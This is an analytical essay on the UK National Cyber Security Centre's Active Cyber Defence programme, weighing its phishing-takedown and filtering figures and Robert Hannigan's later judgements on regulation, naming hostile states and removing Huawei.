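Levy published an assessment in February 2018. It showed that in 2017 the centre secured the removal of 18,067 phishing sites posing as the British government. The median time such a site stayed up fell from 42 hours to 10.

This is the best evidence that the programme worked, because it measures how long criminals had to use each site, wherever it was. But half the sites still lasted more than 10 hours. If most victims click soon after an email arrives, taking sites down sooner prevents fewer losses than you might expect from the figures.

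The other prominent result was a fall in Britain's share of the world's phishing sites. Hannigan says it dropped from 5.5 per cent to 2.9 per cent, while global phishing rose by an estimated 50 per cent in the same year. If there were 100,000 phishing sites worldwide at the start, Britain would have hosted 5,500 of them. After the rise, it would have hosted 2.9 per cent of 150,000, or 4,350. The number in Britain would therefore have fallen by about 21 per cent, although its share fell by almost half.

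Even this estimate is sensitive to small differences in the figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC’s ‘Active Cyber Defence’ Initiative Boasts Impressive First-Year Results* gave slightly different shares from the same assessment, a fall from 5.3 per cent in June 2016 to 3.1 per cent in November 2017. With those shares and the same global growth, the number of British sites would have fallen by only 12 per cent. The growth figure also covers one year, while those dates are 17 months apart.

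A bigger problem is that a phishing site's location reveals little about where its victims are. Criminals can rob someone in Leeds with a fake HMRC page on a French server as easily as with one on a British server. The falling share fits Levy's joke about France, but it shows that criminals moved their websites, not that they stopped targeting British people.

Hannigan reports that in one month email providers did not deliver 30.3 million forged messages, but that month was exceptional. ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK* gave the monthly average as 4.5 million. The number of messages from false gov.uk addresses fell consistently during the year, and Hannigan suggests that criminals were tiring of using these addresses. That may well be true, but some could have switched to similar-looking domains, which these figures would not include.

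By December 2017 the public sector's DNS service was answering 1.23 billion requests a week. In a single week it blocked 273,329, or roughly one in 4,500. Only 5,768 of these were unique, and the rest were repeats. Hannigan is right that the service stopped government users from reaching malicious sites, but the number of blocked requests does not show how many people were saved from fraud.

### Later evidence, and the problem of cause

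The second year's results were encouraging for HMRC. Computer Weekly reported that the number of fake HMRC sites fell from 16,064 in 2017 to 6,752 in 2018. Over the same period, however, the number of phishing sites the centre took down in Britain rose from 121,479 to 142,203. The rise could mean that there was more phishing or that Netcraft had become better at finding it, and the takedown totals alone are not enough to tell which.

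*Active Cyber Defence*, the NCSC's report on the programme's sixth year, put Britain's share of global phishing at 1.7 per cent in December 2022. It acknowledged that the centre could not "directly attribute this trend" to takedowns, but also said that "we have made the UK a less attractive jurisdiction" for scammers. The second statement is plausible, since a fraudster gains little from a host that removes sites within hours, but the centre had no comparison group to support this causal claim. Hosting companies might have improved their own checks, or criminals might have found cheaper servers elsewhere.

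By then, all central government organisations had adopted a strict DMARC policy. The report also found that schools using Mail Check, the centre's tool for setting up DMARC and other email protections, were over four times more likely to have a secure policy. This may be partly because schools that already cared about security were more likely to sign up.

Takedown was much less effective against some other kinds of fraud. In 2022 phishing pages in Britain stayed up for a median of seven hours, but fake shops lasted 414 hours, or more than 17 days, down from 1,113 hours the year before.

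The King's College study is the main independent assessment. Stevens and his colleagues concluded that the programme had brought "genuine benefits" to the public sector, and found no serious technical obstacle to extending it. They compared its benefits to street lighting, which helps everyone who walks home at night without their having to opt in. They also identified a risk that a takedown might remove a server which police or intelligence officers were secretly watching, which the centre's statistics would not show. Their judgement of the policy was independent, but they met Levy and his colleagues and relied largely on the centre's own figures, so they did not independently measure the programme's effects.

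### What still runs in 2026

The centre gradually opened several services to schools, charities and other organisations outside central government. But in August 2024, Whitehouse and Ellison announced in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* that the centre would now provide only what the market could not, and would aim to hand most successful new services to another public body or a company within three years.

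Web Check and Mail Check were the first major services to close. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025) reported that both would close by 31 March 2026 and that the centre was urging users to find commercial replacements. Blankitt's *NCSC Mail Check switched off* confirms that they closed on that date, though Blankitt sells a replacement and so has an interest in saying so. Some of the checks continue in other services. Subscribers to Early Warning and DNS Check were to keep receiving findings of the same kind, and the centre also offers a simpler check of email security.

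The closures are hard to reconcile with the programme's original purpose. Hannigan had argued in 2015 that the market was not giving people enough protection. In 2022 the number of schools, colleges and universities using Mail Check rose by 743 and the number of charities by 222, while the number of local councils fell. The market may now offer these organisations good products, but many have little money to spend on security.

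The takedown service is still running. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports 1.2 million takedowns in the past year, with more than half of phishing addresses removed within an hour. It puts Britain's share of global phishing at between 1 and 2 per cent. Netcraft is describing its own work, but the figures are consistent with the earlier trend. Netcraft has also begun warning the owners of vulnerable systems who have not signed up for any service. DNS filtering continued and protected more than 13,000 schools by 2025, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. In late 2026 the NCSC (2026) still listed Active Cyber Defence services on its website.

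When Hannigan wrote in 2019, the centre's filtering protected the government but not the public. In May 2024 the centre extended it to the public through Share and Defend, a service close to what Osborne had proposed more than eight years earlier. According to Computer Weekly, the centre combines reports from the public, information from security companies and records of takedowns, then sends the resulting lists to internet providers, which block the sites for their customers in near real time. A taxpayer who opens the fake refund at home may now have the same protection as a civil servant, if their internet provider takes part.

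Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* gives some idea of the service's scale. As with the earlier DNS figures, a blocked attempt is not necessarily a prevented crime, because one person may click several times and many people would have left the site without entering anything.

### The name, and the case against hitting back

Levy explained that "active" in the programme's name meant "getting off our backside and doing something". Elsewhere, especially in the United States, "active cyber defence" often means hacking back, or breaking into an attacker's computers in retaliation, which the British programme did not do. Hannigan came to think that the name was "probably not helpful".

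The way ministers launched Active Cyber Defence can't have helped. Philip Hammond, Osborne's successor as chancellor, announced the programme on 1 November 2016 in a speech that also covered retaliation. The Atlantic Council's *UK Announces New Policy on Cyber Attacks* (2016) had "We Will Strike Back in Kind" in its headline and a diagram of Active Cyber Defence as an illustration.

Hannigan did not object in principle to attacking other people's computers. While running GCHQ, he shared responsibility with military colleagues for the National Offensive Cyber Programme, which developed Britain's ability to do so. In January 2016, on Cameron's instructions, GCHQ began a long campaign against ISIS's media operations. But he thinks retaliating against hostile states is "rarely a feasible response" outside a full conflict.

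One reason is that Western countries are more open than the authoritarian states that attack them, and so have more to lose from an exchange of attacks. Another is that they will not do some of the things their opponents do. Russia cut off power to Ukrainian homes to put political pressure on the country, and Hannigan says Western democracies would not consider such an act lawful or consistent with their values. They could try to hit only the people responsible for an attack, but he expects this to be difficult in practice. He is also sceptical of using a cyber attack as a show of force, because losing a target important enough to impress a hostile government would probably harm ordinary people.

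He would rather name the attackers publicly, impose economic sanctions and isolate the government diplomatically. He criticises Britain for being slow to name attackers, and thinks that firmer and earlier accusations might have restrained some of them. His case against retaliation is persuasive, particularly from someone who knew what Britain's offensive programme could do. His case for the alternatives is weaker, because he gives no example of a state that stopped its attacks in response to them.

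## How did Hannigan later judge the centre, and has the record borne him out?

Two years after leaving GCHQ, Hannigan thought the centre had started well but needed more experts, steadier funding and more specific advice. He was more critical of British governments, which he thought had been too slow to regulate and to name hostile states. Events have largely supported him on both points. His view of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has held up less well, because ministers later ordered the kind of equipment removal he had called arguably impossible.

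### The verdict of 2019

In his 2019 paper, Hannigan wrote that what he had seen and heard from outside government was "broadly encouraging". Companies had one authority to turn to, and its guidance ranged from plain advice for charities to blogs on encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The centre had helped with most of the high-profile incidents since 2016. It was also accrediting university departments and running CyberFirst, a training programme for young people modelled on an Israeli one. Its first competition for girls drew about 8,000 entrants. But he called such schemes "micro-interventions", because nobody was tackling the national curriculum or teacher training on the scale he thought necessary.

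Hannigan's criticisms were mostly about capacity. The centre relied too heavily on a few technical experts on its management board and their immediate teams, and it struggled to recruit more. It needed longer-term funding because the programme that funded it was nearing its end. Companies still doubted that government would share threat information quickly enough to be useful. Hannigan also reported a common complaint that the centre's guidance set out broad aims without telling practitioners what to do. The centre had not yet faced the worst kind of attack, or the bad publicity that he thought was bound to come.

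By then he was working for the security company BlueVoyant and advising the consultancy McKinsey. Stricter rules tend to make companies buy more security services, so his call for regulation suited his employer. But he also argued that manufacturers should build security into their products instead of leaving customers to pay for it separately, which would leave companies like BlueVoyant with less to sell. He admitted that the cyber industry had "some self-interest" in the existing arrangement.

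### WannaCry and the missing C1

Hannigan admits that he and his colleagues underestimated the volume of attacks the centre would have to deal with. He puts the first year's total at about 600. Around the time of the centre's official opening in February 2017, Ciaran Martin said that Britain had suffered 188 serious attacks in three months. That rate would give about 750 a year, which is roughly consistent with Hannigan's figure.

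In 2018 the centre adopted a clearer system for ranking incidents:

| Category | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| C1 | A national emergency, with sustained disruption of essential services that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life |
| C2 | A serious impact on a large part of the population, the economy or government |
| C3 | A serious impact on a large organisation or on wider government |
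| C4 | A threat to a medium-sized organisation |
| C5 | A threat to a small organisation |
| C6 | An attack on an individual, with the police leading the response |

Hannigan considered WannaCry, the ransomware attack of May 2017, close in scale to the top category. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The National Audit Office found later that year that WannaCry had affected at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. It stopped spreading when a security researcher registered a web address that the malware checked before running.

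Britain was therefore lucky, and WannaCry was only a partial test of the centre. The auditors also found that the health service had never rehearsed for a national cyber attack, so it was not immediately clear who should lead its response. The centre was created partly to settle that question, but it could not make hospitals rehearse or install updates.

The centre has not publicly declared a C1 incident, a national emergency, in its first ten years. Such an incident would be hard to keep quiet, and press coverage of the centre's 2026 annual review mentions none. In the year to August 2026, the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, meaning they fell in the top three categories, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The fall from 204 such incidents the year before does not by itself show that attackers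 did less damage.

Hannigan's observation that the centre had not been through a C1 attack still appears to hold, although two attacks have met parts of the definition. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier the previous year had contributed to a patient's death, but that attack damaged an essential service in only one part of the country. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of an attack in 2025 at about £196 million, and the centre said the disruption helped to hold British economic growth to 0.1 per cent that quarter, but no essential service was cut off.

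### Information, people and money

Officials had disagreed from the start about the value of sharing information. Some believed that if every organisation pooled what it knew about threats, the country would be halfway to being secure. The centre's own experts were more doubtful, because they thought combining huge amounts of overlapping data was difficult and of little use unless someone could then tell members what to do first. By 2019 the information-sharing partnership CiSP had more than 4,000 member organisations, and Hannigan suspected its size might be making it less useful.

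The centre has since sent out more information that individual organisations can act on. In the year to August 2026, its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected break-in. A company can do more with a message about its own network than with a general bulletin, so this goes some way towards the two-way exchange Hannigan wanted. He also complained about speed, which this figure does not measure.

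The centre also survived the departures of its best-known founders, Ciaran Martin in 2020 and Ian Levy in 2022. Richard Horne is now chief executive, and Ollie Whitehouse is chief technology officer. Their appointments show that the centre could replace its leaders, but not how many experts of similar quality work below them.

Evidence at the time supported Hannigan's worry about money. In March 2019, a month after his paper, the National Audit Office reported that the government had moved or lent more than a third of the national programme's planned funding for its first two years to other security priorities, including counter-terrorism. Ministers still tend to attach money to named projects. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* £70 million for a new centre to find weaknesses across the economy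 and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks. These substantial sums do not guarantee a steady budget for the centre's ordinary work.

### Too slow to regulate

Hannigan's broadest criticism was that Britain had relied too much on persuasion and too little on law. He contrasted it with New York State, whose detailed 2017 rules had changed what financial companies spent on security, and with California, which was starting to regulate internet-connected devices. Britain had published a voluntary code for makers of such devices in October 2018. He thought its advice was sensible but expected manufacturers to resist the extra cost.

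He used a cheap security camera to explain why the market would not solve the problem. If criminals hijack the camera to attack someone else, it will probably keep working as a camera. The owner notices nothing and the manufacturer loses no sales, so neither has much reason to pay for better security.

Parliament eventually accepted that persuasion was not enough, and since April 2024 British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices. Manufacturers must also provide a way to report security flaws and say how long they will supply updates. These duties match the first three of the voluntary code's 13 guidelines and took effect five and a half years after the code appeared. Hannigan was right about the direction of policy, though he may have judged its pace too generously.

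The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has moved more slowly. It would extend the existing rules for essential services to more of the companies they depend on, including data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. It would not cover most of the public sector. Ministers introduced it in 2025, and by November 2026 it had been in development for more than five years, according to Alexander Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

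In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to help it learn from security incidents involving AI (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The House of Lords defeated ministers twice that month, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. On 24 November MPs rejected one of the Lords' amendments by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), so the two Houses still disagreed over the text nearly eight years after Hannigan's complaint.

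He had also predicted that governments would make software companies liable for flaws that exposed their customers. He saw that this would be difficult, because every version of Windows has flaws and a court would have to decide which ones resulted from carelessness. The government's 2026 budget included plans to consult on such liability, but ministers have not yet decided whether to introduce it.

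### More regulation, but not by the centre

Hannigan wanted stronger rules but opposed giving the centre the power to enforce them, because he saw technical advice and enforcement as separate jobs. He wanted each industry's own regulator to enforce the rules.

In 2025 the centre itself publicly pressed for a change of policy, calling for a "strategic policy agenda" after efforts to improve insecure technology had stalled. Whitehouse wrote that engineers knew how to build secure products but that commercial incentives to do so were too weak. Hannigan had said something similar in 2015 and again in 2019.

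Hannigan is less consistent about what the rules should look like. In one chapter he defends the centre's preference for principles and outcomes, which he thought more likely to change behaviour than a checklist. In a later chapter he praises New York's prescriptive rules and concedes that an approach based on outcomes can produce "broad aspirations" with too little detail for practitioners. He also acknowledges that detailed rules soon become outdated as technology changes, but he never says how detailed he thinks the rules should be.

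His division of labour also depends on regulators having enough staff and expertise. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee was still urging ministers to make sure they had both.

### Naming the attackers

Hannigan gave three reasons for Britain's reluctance to accuse other states: political caution, fear that its defences could not withstand retaliation, and the habit among intelligence officers of hiding what they know. He wrote that the United States had been bolder, but he misdated its charges against Iranian hackers to 2012. It announced them in 2016, two years after charging Chinese military officers. The mistake weakens his timeline, but his contrast between the two countries still holds, because Britain did not formally blame North Korea for WannaCry until many months after the attack.

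By the time he wrote, the policy was changing. After Russian agents used a chemical weapon in Salisbury in 2018, the centre joined its American counterparts in exposing operations by Russian military intelligence. That December, Britain and the United States blamed China's Ministry of State Security for a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems.

Britain has since named attackers more readily, though not always quickly. The Electoral Commission discovered in 2022 that hackers had entered its systems the year before, but ministers did not blame actors linked to the Chinese state until March 2024. Britain was faster after an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which it and the European Union attributed within a year to a unit of Russia's FSB security service. The centre said the attack could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded.

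The restraint that Hannigan hoped earlier accusations might bring is harder to find. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the 12 months to May 2026, and that about three-quarters had links to hostile states. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), gives a shorter period and attributes all the attacks to states. On either account, the attacks have continued despite public blame. There might have been more without it, but nobody can measure that.

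### Removing Huawei

BT, Britain's largest telecommunications company, chose Huawei equipment for its network in 2003. The government then needed a way to check the equipment, and eventually settled on an evaluation centre that Huawei paid for. Engineers there, vetted by GCHQ, searched the company's products for weaknesses. GCHQ chaired the centre's oversight board, and the NCSC took over GCHQ's role in 2016.

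Hannigan had been ultimately responsible for the technical oversight, so he was partly defending his own work. He argued that Britain understood Huawei better than any other government outside China, and that the evaluators had found no evidence of Chinese state activity through the company. But he acknowledged the method's limits. The engineers could not always confirm that the code they inspected was the code running in the network. In 2018 the oversight board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Huawei's equipment posed no unmanaged risk to national security. Britain also lacked the experts to repeat the exercise for every foreign supplier.

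Hannigan did not think a ban was the answer, and wrote that even if the government declared Huawei untrustworthy, removing its equipment would "arguably be impossible". In July 2020 the government ordered operators to stop buying Huawei equipment for 5G networks by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the decision, with earlier restrictions, to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. They later extended the deadline for removing Huawei from the most sensitive core parts of the networks by 11 months, to the end of 2023.

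This counts against Hannigan's prediction, although the order did not require operators to remove everything Huawei had supplied for fixed-line broadband. Removal was slow and expensive, but the government could order it and companies could plan for it. It is not yet clear whether they can finish by the final deadline.

The way ministers reached the decision was closer to what he had recommended. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from some of its usual chip technology, and the NCSC advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk from the company's future equipment. This advice gave ministers a technical reason for the ban, although American policy had created that reason.

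### The centre's record and the country's

In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee wrote in *Are we ready?* that Britain was underprepared for potentially catastrophic risks and that the government appeared complacent. The committee considered power cuts, water shortages and biological hazards as well as cyber attacks, and it was judging the country and its ministers, not the centre. It described dozens of committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected, which was much the same complaint companies had made about cyber security before 2016.

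The committee proposed, among other measures, a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). Hannigan had been wary of appointing a minister for cyber security, because such posts tended to go to junior ministers with little influence even over their own departments. A seat in the Cabinet would partly meet that objection.

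Witnesses were especially worried about the public sector. Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director at the Government Cyber Unit, told the committee that the sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". A National Audit Office report of January 2025 also found significant gaps in the security of 58 critical government systems and counted at least 228 outdated systems still in use. The centre can advise a department to replace an old system, but the department has to fund and carry out the replacement.

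*Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported that 51 per cent of MPs surveyed by NCC Group, a security company with an interest in the subject, said the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks.

The centre bears some responsibility for the country's weaknesses, because Hannigan listed changing people's behaviour among the principles behind it. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws in internet-connected systems. Even groups linked to states often used flaws that already had a fix. After ten years of clearer guidance, too few organisations were installing the fixes, which fits Hannigan's argument about a plateau.

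Launching the 2026 review, Horne blamed neglected security weaknesses on decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including keeping old systems running to save money. He expected an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, because AI lets attackers find and exploit these weaknesses on a much larger scale. The centre also thinks AI can favour defenders, who control their own systems and can change them. A trial on live government networks had already found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

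### Hannigan's later views

In The Cipher Brief's *Former GCHQ Chief*, an interview from a conference in Riyadh, Hannigan discussed the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and on airport baggage software, which dates the conversation to autumn 2025. Without mentioning the centre, he said people still expected government to defend everybody, which was impossible with its limited resources. Government "can advise, it can regulate", but companies had to protect themselves and prepare to recover.

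This is consistent with his argument in 2015 that the state should take on more of the burden, which he had always limited to basic attacks. His 2019 paper also warned against suggesting that the centre would "do" security for everyone. But his view of regulation had changed. He now thought that Britain was "getting there" on making companies answer for the security of their suppliers, as the European Union already did.

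His 2024 book, *Counter-Intelligence*, is mainly about what other organisations can learn about solving problems from GCHQ and its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park, so it reveals less about his views on cyber policy.

When the interviewer asked how much AI worried him, he talked about the risks of adopting it carelessly rather than about criminals using it. He was particularly concerned about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from. He feared that companies would build AI into everything and try to secure it afterwards, as they had done with software for the previous 20 or 30 years.
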